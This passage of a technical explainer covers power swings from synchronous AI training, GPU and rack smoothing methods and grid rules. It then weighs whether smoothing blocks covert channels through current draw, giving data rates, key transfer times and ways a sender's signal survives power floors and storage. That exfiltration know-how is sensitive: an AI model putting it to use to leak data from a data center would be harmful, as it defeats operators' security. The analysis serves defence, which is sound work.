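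2. The GPUs exchange and combine their results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. Their calculating circuits have little to do, and their draw can fall almost to idle.
3. All GPUs start the next step together, and their draw jumps back up.

Power also drops when a fault stops the job or when the GPUs save a checkpoint, a copy of the model that lets the job restart after a failure. Programmers can overlap some of the communication with computation, but most jobs still pause at the end of each step. Training methods that don't synchronize the GPUs would avoid the swings, but they can make the model less accurate.

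The servers in an ordinary data center do unrelated work, so the changes in their power draw largely cancel. If 10,000 servers vary independently, their total draw varies only about 100 times as much as one server's, because the variation grows with the square root of their number, whereas if they vary in step, it varies 10,000 times as much. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating.

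GPUs in a real cluster don't all change their power draw at exactly the same time. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data center with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Even in synchronous training, different GPUs and racks reached peak power milliseconds apart. Offsets that small smooth out very fast changes in the combined power draw but barely affect a swing that lasts a second.

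### What the swings can damage

Generators cannot keep up with such sudden changes. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) examines a 40-megawatt cluster whose draw fell at up to 193.7 megawatts per second when a fault stopped the job. At that rate, the whole load would disappear in about a fifth of a second. A large modern gas turbine may be able to change its output by only 0.5 megawatts per second. When demand changes faster than generators can follow, the grid's voltage and frequency leave their safe range.

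Repeated swings can do damage even when a single swing of the same size would be harmless. Power lines and generators have natural frequencies at which they oscillate. A load that swings at one of these frequencies adds energy in every cycle, so the oscillation can grow. Choukse and colleagues list three ranges:

| Frequency | What can oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 hertz | Regions of the grid joined by long transmission lines |
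| 1 to 2.5 hertz | Generators in the same plant or in neighboring plants |
| 7 to over 100 hertz | The turbines and generator on one shaft, which twist it back and forth |

Twisting can weaken or break the shaft. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 hertz as an example of a frequency range a utility might restrict. They measured a large training job on NVIDIA H100 GPUs and found its power swings concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from once every five seconds to three times a second. Jensen and colleagues, using a version of the same recording, found that the deepest dips came about 22 seconds apart.

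In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida produced a power oscillation of about 200 megawatts that continued until operators took the unit out of service. The oscillation caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues warn that the power draw of a large training job could swing by much more.

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has already seen power oscillations from large customers. Its presentation *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) reports oscillations of about 40 megawatts in July 2024 and about 50 megawatts in October 2024. The October oscillation repeated 23 times per second. Most large loads in Texas are data centers or cryptocurrency mines, so AI training was not necessarily the cause.

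A utility can limit how quickly a site's demand rises or falls, and how far it may vary over a short period. It can also limit the share of the variation that falls within the dangerous frequencies, for example to 20 percent.

### How a GB200 smooths its own draw

NVIDIA introduced power smoothing in the GB200. An operator programs each GPU with a profile that controls its draw from the start of a job to the end:

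1. When the job starts, the draw rises no faster than a set ramp rate, in watts per second.
2. While the job runs, the GPU burns extra power whenever its work would take it below the power floor.
3. When the work stops, the GPU stays at the floor for a set time, the stop delay.
4. If no work arrives by then, the draw falls at a second ramp rate.

A long stop delay wastes energy after a job ends, but a short one can slow a job that has only paused, because the GPU has to ramp up again.

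The GPU's own power controller applies the floor using hardware counters, without waiting for software. Choukse and colleagues say the delay can be very small but give no figure. They tested the feature on real GB200s with an artificial load and a floor at 65 percent of TDP. To estimate its effect on training, they simulated a floor at 90 percent of TDP on the recording from the H100 job, which raised energy use by 10.5 percent.

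The overhead depends on how long the pauses last and how far power drops during them. A GPU that runs at its TDP 87 percent of the time and at a fifth of its TDP the rest of the time would have about the same overhead. Lowering the floor to 65 percent would cut that GPU's overhead to about 7 percent but allow much larger power swings.

Even at its strictest settings, the GB200 can't hold its power draw constant. Operators can set the power floor no higher than 90 percent of TDP. GPUs can also exceed their TDP for about 50 milliseconds at a time, as long as their average over a second stays within it, and operators can't cap these peaks below 110 percent of TDP. The draw can therefore still vary by 20 percent of TDP, or 240 watts on a GPU with a TDP of 1,200 watts.

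If a utility allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts, the GB200 feature alone could not meet the limit. Choukse and colleagues suggest adding software smoothing in such cases.

Burning power also wears out the hardware, so the GB200 has a counter that tracks how much of the feature's life remains. Choukse and colleagues expect the feature to last reasonably well compared with a GPU's typical five-year service life, but say only years of use in training will show whether it does.

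### What the GB300's power shelf adds

The GB300 uses stored energy to smooth short power swings and burns extra power only when a job stops. The power supplies in its power shelf contain electrolytic capacitors that hold 65 joules per GPU. According to NVIDIA, the capacitors take up about half the volume of each power supply.

Two other mechanisms handle the start and end of a job. At the start, a controller caps each GPU's power and raises the cap gradually. At the end, when software detects that the GPU's average power has fallen to idle, it switches on a power burner in the hardware. The burner holds the draw steady in case work resumes, then lowers it at a rate the grid can handle. If work resumes, the burner switches off at once.

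NVIDIA compared the old and new power supplies on a GB200 rack that was training a language model. The new ones cut peak grid demand by 30 percent and removed most of the rapid variation. A lower peak lets an operator run more racks within the same power limit. NVIDIA also planned to offer the new power supplies for GB200 racks.

Sixty-five joules is a small store. A full rack of 72 GPUs has 4,680 joules, or 1.3 watt-hours, about a tenth of what a phone battery holds. Suppose a GPU's draw switches between two levels and spends half of each cycle at each. To hide the swing completely, the capacitors must store:

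energy in joules = swing in watts ÷ (4 × frequency in hertz)

Smoothing a 1,000-watt swing that repeats once a second takes 250 joules of storage. With 65 joules per GPU, the capacitors can completely hide such a swing only if it repeats faster than about 4 hertz, and most of the swings in the H100 job are slower than that. Jensen and colleagues similarly estimate that the GB300's capacitors cover changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds. The 30 percent result probably came from a job with short dips, which take less energy to fill.

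NVIDIA's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has about six times as much storage, 400 joules per GPU. That is enough to completely hide a 1,000-watt swing at frequencies down to about 0.6 hertz. The GPUs also monitor how full the capacitors are and adjust their smoothing accordingly. Choukse and colleagues called for this kind of coordination in 2025, because a GPU that detects that the stored energy is running low can start burning power before the capacitors are empty.

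NVIDIA reports that the new system cuts peak current by up to 25 percent and removes the need for "massive battery packs" to handle large swings. The 25 percent can't be compared directly with the GB300's 30 percent, which was a cut in peak power during one job. NVIDIA planned to ship the racks in the second half of 2026.

### Filling the pauses with software

Software can smooth power on GPUs without these hardware features by running extra calculations during pauses. The timing is difficult because power drops if the extra work starts late, and training slows if the work stops late.

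Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that reads each GPU's activity counters every millisecond. When activity drops below a set level, Firefly starts multiplying matrices, which can raise the GPU's power draw to its full TDP. The counters do not separate Firefly's work from the training job's, so Firefly has to pause regularly to check whether training has resumed. Firefly slowed training by less than 5 percent.

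Reading the counters so frequently takes up many CPU cores and much of the link between CPU and GPU. The GPU's more reliable power readings arrive only every 100 milliseconds, which is too slow to track a 20-hertz swing, which repeats every 50 milliseconds. Firefly also shares a GPU context with the training job, so a crash in one can bring down the other. When a cloud customer controls the GPUs, the provider cannot run Firefly without the customer's help.

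At Meta, Ardestani and colleagues considered starting the extra work only when training paused. Triggering it from the training software would have required major changes to PyTorch, the framework that software uses. Triggering it from power measurements was too slow, because the rack's power supplies average their readings over a second and Meta's monitoring system collects them only every few seconds.

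The smoother runs constantly, sending instructions to the GPU's matrix-calculation circuits and measuring how long they take. If its instructions slow down, the training job must be using the same part of the GPU, so the smoother stops work there. It uses only data held in the chip's registers, so it doesn't compete with training for memory.

This smoother can add nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3 percent. On a large training cluster, it removed the pulses that training caused in the site's power draw. Engineers can turn it on with a single software setting.

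Ardestani and colleagues do not report how much energy the smoother wastes. If pauses took up 10 percent of the time and it drew 800 watts throughout them, it would add an average of 80 watts per GPU, or 6.6 megawatts across the cluster.

### Batteries and filters in the rack

A large enough energy store in the rack could remove most of the variation in power draw without burning extra power. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that sits between the building's supply and the rack. They tested its effect on training loads in an April 2026 paper and explained its circuits in a September paper.

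The prototype's first stage is a passive filter of coils and capacitors that weakens changes faster than about 4 hertz, and the second is a battery that handles slower ones. Sensors measure the current going into the rack, and when it drops, an analog circuit sends the surplus to the battery. When the current rises, the battery supplies the difference. The circuit values in the September paper imply that the battery stage can respond to changes of up to about 10,000 hertz, or within tens of microseconds.

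The battery's contribution then fades, and the building's supply gradually takes over. After a sudden change in the rack's draw, the supply covers 63 percent of the gap in 10 seconds and 95 percent in 30. Its fastest rate of change is:

maximum ramp rate = swing in watts × 0.1 per second

An engineer can change the 0.1 to suit a local limit, but gentler ramps need a larger battery. The minimum storage in joules is the swing in watts divided by this number, so at 0.1 a 1,000-watt swing needs 10,000 joules. That is about 150 times what the GB300 stores per GPU and 25 times what the Vera Rubin stores.

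The table shows how much of a 1,000-watt swing would remain if the draw spent half of each cycle at the high level and half at the low level. The first two columns of results assume that the capacitors can use all their energy and the GPU burns no extra power. The last column uses the slow-fan formula, with 10 seconds in place of 30.

| How often the swing repeats | GB300 capacitors | Vera Rubin capacitors | Battery and filter |
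|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 0% | 0% | Under 0.3% |
| 3 times a second | 22% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Once a second | 74% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Every 5 seconds | 95% | 68% | 12% |
| Every 22 seconds | 99% | 93% | 50% |

The capacitors would work better on dips that last less than half the cycle and worse on larger swings. NVIDIA's power caps and burner can smooth some of the remaining variation, but this uses extra energy.

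Jensen and colleagues used the prototype to power a programmable load that reproduced training power patterns. As predicted, the power drawn from the supply never changed by more than 10 percent of the rated power per second. This was a 10-kilowatt test, and a working AI rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts, although engineers routinely combine smaller power supplies in parallel to deliver more power.

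The prototype's parts cost about $3,500, or 35 cents per watt. At that price per watt, the equipment for a GB200 rack would cost less than 1.25 percent of the rack's estimated $3.7 million cost. Much of the prototype's cost came from an oversized battery that used less than 1 percent of its capacity. In a simulation, a battery used this lightly lasted about 10 years with deep, frequent swings and 60 years with gentler ones.

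The battery and converters lose some energy, so a separate program corrects the battery's charge every five seconds. If this program fails, the fast smoothing continues until the battery drifts too close to full or empty. If a whole unit fails, only that rack's power swings reach the building.

Jensen and colleagues compared their prototype with software that burned power, on an old server with two consumer GPUs. The April paper reports that the prototype used 19 percent less energy than the software, while the September paper reports that the software used 19 percent more than the prototype. These figures don't match, because 19 percent less for the prototype means 23 percent more for the software. Much of the difference in energy use came from the warm-up before training, which only the software needed. The warm-up would hardly matter over a run lasting weeks.

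### How the methods compare

| Method | What it measures | Response time | What it wastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 power smoothing | GPU activity and power, in hardware | Very short, but no published figure | 10.5% more energy with a 90% floor (simulated) |
| GB300 power shelf | Storage charge, and average GPU power for the burner | Fast for the capacitors, slower for the burner | Burned energy after work stops |
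| Firefly | GPU activity counters | Readings every millisecond | Under 5% of training speed, burned energy and processor time |
| Meta's always-on smoother | Delay in its own instructions | No published figure | Under 3% of training speed, and up to 800 watts per GPU during pauses |
| Battery and filter | Current into the rack | Tens of microseconds | Losses in the battery and converters |

Choukse and colleagues recommend using rack storage for the regular power swings of training, and GPU smoothing for starts, stops and when the storage runs out. Storage large enough for a full start or stop would take up a lot of space and rarely be useful. They also recommend a system that monitors the site for dangerous frequencies, slows the GPUs if it detects one and disconnects equipment if that fails.

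The rack is a good place for energy storage because it already converts alternating current to direct current. A single battery for the whole site would need at least as much capacity as the rack units combined, because the racks' power draw rises and falls together, and the wiring inside the building would still carry the swings. Many site batteries also work on longer timescales. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of storage methods, gives typical response times of milliseconds to seconds for rack storage and minutes to hours for grid-scale batteries. The storage's location also matters for security, because a sensor between the GPU and the storage can still pick up the original swings.

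### Which grid rules require smoothing

No North America-wide rule yet requires AI data centers to smooth their power draw. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grid, took a step toward one on May 4, 2026, when it issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, an alert at the most serious of its three levels. The alert lists seven actions for grid companies, including collecting each data center's expected ramp rates, studying where it could make the grid unstable and installing recorders to capture its behavior.

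The alert sets no limit on swings. Grid companies only have to acknowledge it and report their progress on its seven actions. According to the alert, they face no penalty if they don't implement the actions, though NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes them as actions the companies must implement.

Binding standards may follow, because NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposes registering large computing sites as a new category of grid user, subject to its reliability standards. The draft covers sites that draw at least 20 megawatts, connect at 60 kilovolts and contain more than 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Mandatory standards for data centers would also need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

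Texas has a binding rule for a different problem, which is large computing sites dropping off the grid during ordinary disturbances. ERCOT had recorded many such events since 2022. Its *PUCT Report* (2026) sets out requirements, in force since August 1, 2026, for these sites to stay connected through brief disturbances in voltage or frequency. After a deep voltage dip, a site must return to at least 90 percent of its earlier draw within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Most sites that were already running or had firm connection agreements by November 14, 2025 are exempt.

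Alberta comes closest to requiring smoothing. *Guide to AESO Connection Requirements for Transmission-Connected Data Centres* (Safari, Hajian and colleagues, 2026) explains the rules of the province's grid operator, which issues each data center its own technical requirements. The guide covers oscillations and ramping separately, and limits ramping to 300 megawatts per half hour, or 10 megawatts per minute. The 40-megawatt cluster in the study by Jensen and colleagues changed its draw more than 1,000 times as fast as that limit, though only for a moment. A limit measured over half an hour would not by itself rule out swings that last a second.

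Elsewhere, much depends on what each utility asks for when it connects a data center. Jensen and colleagues report that some new projects have been refused because training could make the grid unstable. Every GB300 rack has capacitors, whatever the local rules. But a high power floor uses extra energy, so operators have little reason to set one unless a utility requires it.

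## Do power smoothing and rack storage block data sent through current draw?

Power smoothing and rack storage probably block part of the data. Storage in a rack should greatly weaken slow signals measured on the rack's cable from outside, but not those measured by a sensor between the servers and the storage. A GPU's power floor covers only part of the GPU's power range and none of the CPU's. No published study appears to have tested a covert channel on a GPU rack with smoothing turned on, so this answer is an inference from attacks on ordinary computers, tests of smoothing equipment and theory about household batteries.

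### PowerHammer at the cable and at the panel

For the "line level" attack in *PowerHammer*, the researchers clamped their receiver, a current sensor, around the cable that fed one computer. For the "phase level" attack, they clamped it in the main electrical panel. They didn't need to cut the wire to attach the sensor, and a laptop recorded its output through the audio jack.

The tests covered a quad-core desktop PC, an IBM server with two 750-watt power supplies, and a Raspberry Pi 3, a tiny computer that represented small connected devices.

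| Sender and tap point | Bits per second (bit error rate) |
|---|---|
| Desktop PC, own cable | 333 (0%), 500 (0%), 1,000 (0%) |
| Server, own cable | 100 (0%), 200 (0.96%), 333 (4.8%), 500 (26%) |
| Raspberry Pi, own cable | 5 (1.9%), 10 (4.8%), 20 (18.2%) |
| Desktop PC, electrical panel | 1 (0%), 3 (0%), 5 (1%), 10 (4.2%) |

Each test sent 200 random bits three times, so a measured error rate of 0 percent is compatible with a true rate of up to about half a percent. With ideal error correction, the server would do best at 333 bits per second, which would deliver about 240 useful bits per second. The protocol's markers and error checks lengthen a 256-bit key to 352 bits, so the server could send a key in about two seconds at 200 bits per second, and the PC could send one to the panel in 35 seconds at 10 bits per second.

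The drop between the cable and the panel comes mainly from noise, because every computer, lamp and television on the same supply adds its own current at the panel. The PC's signal was about 0.3 milliamperes there, compared with up to 19 at its own cable. Distance contributes little, because signals in this band lose only about 10 decibels per kilometer of indoor wiring.

The researchers did not test the server at the panel. Above 12 kilohertz, its signal was about 30 times weaker than the PC's, so its data rate at the panel would probably have been below 10 bits per second. A data hall with thousands of servers would also be noisier than their lab.

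Word processing, video and backups on the same processor weakened the channel's signal by at least a quarter but left it usable. Heavy calculation raised the error rate dramatically.

Running the sender inside a virtual machine had a clearer effect, because the software that manages virtual machines kept interrupting it. This lowered the highest frequency the sender could produce from 24 kilohertz to 7. Noise ruined reception below 5 kilohertz, so only about a tenth of the usable band remained. Planted code that takes over the host machine would avoid this limit.

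*PowerHammer* describes drawbacks to every countermeasure it considers. Commercial filters mostly target higher frequencies than the attack uses, because US limits on electrical noise start at 150 kilohertz or above. A filter at the panel would not protect the cables behind it, so stopping the line-level attack would take a filter at every outlet or inside every power supply. The same kind of clamp could monitor the power line for hidden messages, but the researchers expect unreliable results in such a noisy band. Running random background calculations to mask the signal slows the computer. A hardware jammer at the panel would hide the signal only from a sensor there.

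### A server rack at one bit per second

*Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis* (Wolf, Larson and Thornton, 2026) reports a test on a rack of servers at Southern Methodist University. The sender ran in a virtual machine and alternated between full load and idling. The receiver measured voltage at a nearby outlet on the same circuit breaker, so it did not need access to the rack's cable.

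When the virtual machine was idle, the voltage had a noise peak between 30 and 35 kilohertz, which vanished under full load and returned afterwards. When the load changed once per second, the pattern was clear enough to read by eye. At that rate of 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key takes a little over four minutes to send. Adding a third load level made the pattern much harder to read. Wolf and colleagues calculated that their analysis method could resolve up to 7.63 bits per second, but they did not test whether the servers could change state that fast.

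The conditions favored the attacker because the rack had little other activity and the researchers simulated noise on a computer instead of loading the other servers. In those simulations, the receiver still recognized more than 95 percent of samples when the noise was about six times as strong as the signal. The researchers did not claim that this would hold in a busy commercial rack, and they called for a test with real background workloads.

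The cause of the noise is also uncertain. Wolf and colleagues suspect that the fans in the power supplies sped up under load and moved the peak beyond the range they recorded. But the peak followed the load within about a second, while the server fans that Islam's group measured took about a minute to respond. The noise could also come from switching in the power supplies, since Shao and colleagues saw the switching noise they measured shift in frequency as the load changed. Fixed fan speeds would help as a defense only if the fans cause the noise.

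### Slow messages in fast noise

Power smoothing for the grid targets roughly 0.1 to 20 hertz. All three attacks used much higher frequencies on the wire, but the speed at which each sender changed its load suggests that smoothing could still affect them.

| | Frequency on the wire | How often the sender changed its load |
|---|---|---|
| *PowerHammer* | 5 to 24 kilohertz | Thousands of times a second |
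| Wolf and colleagues | 30 to 35 kilohertz, and about 10 | Once a second |
| Shao and colleagues | 40 to 150 kilohertz | About 30 times a second |

The design of a power supply explains the difference. According to Shao and colleagues, current from the outlet first passes through a filter that limits noise above 150 kilohertz. A rectifier then makes it flow in one direction. Next, a power factor correction circuit switches the current up and down very rapidly so that the supply draws it in a smooth wave that matches the voltage. This circuit produces about 380 volts of direct current, which a final stage lowers to 12 volts for the computer's parts.

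The rapid switching leaves a ripple on the building's wiring, typically between 40 and 150 kilohertz. The ripple passes through the input filter because it is below 150 kilohertz. It grows when the computer draws more power, so a receiver can track slow changes in power draw by measuring the ripple's size.

The Shao sender transmitted about 30 bits per second, so its load cycled between high and low power at most 15 times per second, which is within the range that grid smoothing covers. Wolf's sender completed half a cycle per second. If storage keeps a power supply's input current steady, the ripple should stay steady too, and both signals should weaken. PowerHammer is the exception, because its sender switched the load itself at several kilohertz.

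Ripple frequencies differ slightly from one power supply to the next, even between identical models, which lets one receiver separate several senders. Shao and colleagues received data from four computers at once, with error rates between 0 and 6.8 percent, in a lab with more than 30 other machines. They estimate that up to 200 senders could share the band if their frequencies never overlapped. In a rack with a central power shelf, the servers share the shelf's power supplies, so a receiver could separate senders only if they were on different shelves or racks.

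### What the power supply itself absorbs

A power supply also smooths its own draw. *Data Center Control Against Sub-Synchronous Resonance* (2025) describes two control loops in the power factor correction circuit. One compares the direct-current voltage with a target and sets how much current to draw, and the other shapes that current into a wave. When the processor's load jumps, capacitors in the supply cover the difference until the first loop reacts. Shao and colleagues measured a delay of 20 to 30 milliseconds on a Dell server.

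Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rented Oscillations*, a study of power swings from rented servers, give a formula for how much of a change gets through. For the power supply, the share is the size of

(314s + 24,700) ÷ (s² + 314s + 24,700)

where s is 2π times the frequency times the imaginary unit. A similar formula covers the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the servers and the grid. Their settings give these results:

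| Load cycles per second | Share past the power supply | Share past the UPS as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 101% |
| 5 | 104% | 117% |
| 15 | 115% | 113% |
| 100 | 47% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.07% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.0001% |

Slow changes in current draw pass through undiminished, and some grow because the control loops overshoot. Fast changes mostly disappear. Alexakis and colleagues built the model for oscillations of a few hertz and left out switching noise, so the bottom two rows apply it well outside its intended range.

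PowerHammer provides a rough check on the model. Its strongest signal was 19 milliamperes at 220 volts, or about 4 watts. If the PC processor's power draw swung by 60 watts, about 7 percent of the swing reached the cable, over ten times what the model predicts at 10 kilohertz. Part of the gap may come from paths through the power supply that the model leaves out. This suggests that such a calculation should not replace a measurement.

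A GPU may be a poorer source of fast signals than a CPU. Alexakis and colleagues programmed a Blackwell workstation GPU to alternate between high and low power and recorded its power supply. The measured power followed the pattern closely up to about 2 hertz and stopped following it above 5 hertz. Ji's group used different software to make GPU power oscillate at more than 6,000 hertz, so the limit depends on the program and on where the sensor is. Planted code can also use the CPUs that every AI server has.

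### How large a swing can the capacitors hide?

Suppose a program makes a GPU's draw rise and fall smoothly by A watts either side of its average, f times a second. For half of each cycle, the draw is above average by 2A/π watts on average, and half a cycle lasts 1/(2f) seconds. To hide the swing completely, storage has to supply the product of the two:

energy in joules = A ÷ (π × f)

The GB300 stores 65 joules per GPU, and the Vera Rubin rack stores 400. With a controller that responds perfectly, they could hide these amplitudes:

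| Cycles per second | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,042 watts | 12,566 watts |
| 1 | 204 watts | 1,257 watts |
| 0.1 | 20 watts | 126 watts |
| 0.01 | 2 watts | 13 watts |

The power draw of a GPU with a TDP of 1,200 watts can swing at most about 600 watts above or below its average. The GB300's capacitors hold enough energy to hide that whole swing at Shao's 15 cycles per second, a third of it at one cycle per second, and only 3 percent at one cycle every ten seconds.

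Those figures assume that all the GPUs in the rack raise and lower their power draw together, as in synchronous training. Code planted on a single GPU would face a harder task because, if the power supplies share the load evenly, the storage for all 72 GPUs (4,680 joules) would buffer that one GPU's swings. A GPU swinging over its full range would exhaust the storage only if each cycle lasted about 25 seconds or more.

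However, the training job may already be using the storage. Capacitors cannot absorb a surplus when full or fill a dip when empty, so these changes pass through to the cable. A sender could therefore get a stronger signal out during the slow, deep power swings of training, although those swings would also add noise.

The energy calculation sets an upper limit, and a real controller leaves some of each change uncorrected. NVIDIA reports that the new power supplies "largely eliminated" variations at the rack's input but does not say how much of a small change remains. A security team would need that figure to judge whether a covert signal is hidden. Hiding a signal of 10 watts at one cycle per second takes only 3 joules, which the GB300 can easily supply, but it is unknown whether its controller reacts to so small a change.

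Jensen and colleagues publish the frequency response of their battery and filter. The battery stage starts to take effect above 0.016 hertz, and each tenfold increase in frequency beyond that cuts the remaining swing tenfold. About 85 percent of a swing gets through at 0.01 hertz, 16 percent at 0.1 hertz and 1.6 percent at 1 hertz. A 1,000-watt swing once a second would shrink to 16 watts at the rack's input, and the signal's strength, measured as the square of the swing, would fall about 4,000-fold.

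The same swing spread over ten seconds would still be 157 watts at the input. At one such cycle per bit, sending a 256-bit key would take 43 minutes. This kind of storage has less effect on slower signals, so it pushes an attacker toward them.

The prototype's passive filter might also weaken PowerHammer's signal, which lies between 5 and 24 kilohertz. The filter reduces fluctuations at 1,000 hertz, far below where ordinary noise filters start to work, by a factor of about 1,000. If it performs at least as well at PowerHammer's frequencies, it would shrink the signal by a factor of 1,000 or more for a sensor on the building's side. But the prototype's converters add switching noise in that range, and the published tests covered only slow power swings.

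### Signals above the power floor

A power floor fills in dips below its own level and leaves everything above it alone. For a GPU with a TDP of 1,200 watts, a floor at 65 percent is 780 watts and a floor at 90 percent is 1,080. If the floor responds instantly, these swings remain:

| Draw without a floor | No floor | Floor at 65% | Floor at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 to 1,200 watts | 960 watts | 420 watts | 120 watts |
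| 600 to 1,000 watts | 400 watts | 220 watts | 0 watts |
| 900 to 1,100 watts | 200 watts | 200 watts | 20 watts |
| 1,100 to 1,200 watts | 100 watts | 100 watts | 100 watts |

Planted code that varies a GPU's power between 1,100 and 1,200 watts keeps its entire signal even at the highest power floor the GB200 allows. Across eight such GPUs in one server, the swing would total 800 watts, far more than the roughly 20 to 60 watts available to a desktop sender.

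A high floor still limits the attacker. In the first row, it cuts the largest possible swing to an eighth and the signal's strength to about a sixty-fourth. A channel whose signal was originally 1,000 times stronger than the noise would keep about 40 percent of its maximum rate, according to the capacity formula. The floor also forces the sender to run the GPU hard, which may slow the training job and draw attention.

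The floor has no effect on the server's CPUs, memory or fans. All of PowerHammer's signals came from CPU cores, so a sender of that kind could ignore the GPU settings. Rack storage has an advantage here because it smooths the combined draw of everything it feeds.

### Where the sensor sits

Each form of smoothing protects only the cables on its grid side:

| Sensor position | GPU power floor | Storage in the rack | Battery for the whole site |
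|---|---|---|---|
| Between a server and the rack's storage | Some protection | None | None |
| Rack's input cable | Some protection | Most protection | None |
| Feed for the whole hall | Some protection | Most protection | None |
| Grid connection | Some protection | Most protection | Slow changes |

Current inside the rack still fluctuates because NVIDIA designed the servers and the metal bars that supply them to tolerate rapid changes, and uses the capacitors only to smooth the power drawn from the grid. Measurements taken closest to a processor also give the most detail. Kimpson and colleagues cite a test in which a fast probe around a GPU's power cables distinguished training from inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy.

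A maintenance contractor could install a modified power cable or power shelf without logging in to a server, so physical checks on those parts matter more than any smoothing setting. Storage in the rack helps most at the rack's input cable, which is easier to reach, often from the aisle or above the ceiling. A battery for the whole site would not protect that cable.

Farther from the sender, other machines' power draw masks the signal. In a hall of 1,000 servers whose draws vary independently by about 100 watts each, the total would vary by about 3,200 watts, so a 1,000-watt swing from one server would have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.1. The capacity formula then allows at most about 0.14 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth, or 1.4 bits per second over a 10-hertz band. Sending a key at that limit would take about three minutes. Synchronous training would produce far larger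 swings, but their rhythm is regular enough that a receiver could filter out some of them.

An experiment by Alexakis and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. With permission, they made several CPU nodes of one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers switch between high and low load once a second. They measured the voltage in their own laboratory, about a kilometer away, which shared a substation with the machine. The voltage began to oscillate once a second, by 0.2 volts peak to peak.

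The supercomputer reportedly had batteries and flywheels to buffer its power, but the rhythm was still detectable outside. Alexakis and colleagues attribute the rhythm's small size to that storage and to the small share of the machine they controlled. They did not send data, and they do not say whether the storage was meant to smooth changes as short as a second. The nodes had no GPUs, so the result is little evidence about GPU smoothing, but it does show that on-site batteries may not block a slow signal.

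The same study offers a way to trace such signals by comparing each server's power record with the whole site's and calculating how much each server adds to an oscillation. In a simulated site with 5,040 nodes, all 3,455 nodes running three large, rhythmic jobs ranked above every other node. A covert signal from one server would be far smaller than those swings, so the method might miss it unless an operator also measured each rack.

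Kimpson and colleagues accept that a large enough energy store would erase the rhythm of training at a site's power meter, but they did not model one. They also describe any claim about what reaches an outside meter as a prediction until someone measures at the chips and the meter at the same time. Such a measurement would also answer much of the question for covert channels.

### Backup supplies and line filters

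Shao and colleagues plugged a Dell rack server into a small 600-volt-ampere backup supply and repeated their transmission between two rooms. The receiver read every bit correctly, as it had without the backup supply. This type of unit passes power straight through from the outlet and switches to its battery only during a fault, so the ripple could still reach the building's wiring.

Large data centers often use a different design, the double-conversion UPS. *Keeping Data Centers Online in Weak Grids* (2026) describes one in which all power continuously passes through a rectifier, which converts it to direct current, and an inverter, which converts it back. These two stages should weaken the server's ripple much more, so the failed test does not show that a data center's UPS would also fail.

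Even so, a double-conversion UPS would probably pass a slow signal. In the model by Alexakis and colleagues, it passes everything up to about 15 cycles a second. Its rectifier's rapid switching may also create a ripple that follows the total load. Shao and colleagues mention earlier work that used high-frequency voltage noise to estimate the combined power of a data center's servers about once a minute. Though slow and limited to site-wide totals, this method shows that this kind of leak is not limited to desktop computers.

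A cheap plug-in line filter did better than the backup supply, cutting the ripple's amplitude to less than a tenth of its original level. Shao and colleagues recommend it over other hardware defenses. They expect it to shorten the attack's range but not to stop the attack, and they give no error rate for the filtered signal. If the signal began with 1,000 times the power of the noise, a tenfold cut in amplitude would lower its maximum data rate by about two thirds.

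An operator who wants to protect the rack's input cable needs both the filter and the storage. A filter for tens of kilohertz does not reduce the slow changes in power underneath the ripple, so a receiver that measures those changes directly would still detect them. Storage weakens the slow changes but may let fast noise pass. The operator also needs to test the two together between about 20 hertz and 5 kilohertz, a band where none of these attacks worked and few defenders have looked.

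### What household batteries teach about hiding a load

Engineers have studied a similar problem in homes. A smart meter's record of a household's electricity use can reveal when people are in and which appliances they run. A battery behind the meter can hide this by charging and discharging at the right moments. *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery* (2015) measures the leak as mutual information, the number of bits the meter's readings reveal about the household's real demand, and calculates the battery schedule that minimizes it.

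*Increasing Smart Meter Privacy Through Energy Harvesting and Storage Devices* (2013) models a household that uses either zero or one unit of energy in each period, with equal probability. Without a battery, every reading leaks one bit. A battery that holds six units cuts the leak to less than 0.1 bits, and larger batteries bring diminishing improvements. In *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device*, Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor (2017) derived exact results for homes with no battery or an infinite one, and used numerical examples for the sizes in between.

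Most of these results assume that demand follows known statistics. Planted code can choose any pattern it likes, so the relevant results are those that hold for every pattern. *Smart Meter Privacy via the Trapdoor Channel* (2017) proposes a charging rule with a limited leak for arbitrary demand. *Universal Mutual Information Privacy Guarantees for Smart Meters* (2019) bounds the leak using the battery's capacity and the household's peak power. In physical units, its bound comes to roughly

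leak in bits per second = peak power in watts ÷ storage in joules

One bit leaks in the time the load, running at full power, would take to drain the battery. For the household with a six-unit battery, the exact version gives a leak of one seventh of a bit per period. This is slightly more than the leak from random demand, as expected for a worst case.

Applied to a GPU whose draw can vary by 1,000 watts, the bound gives:

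| Storage per GPU | Maximum leak | Time for a 256-bit key |
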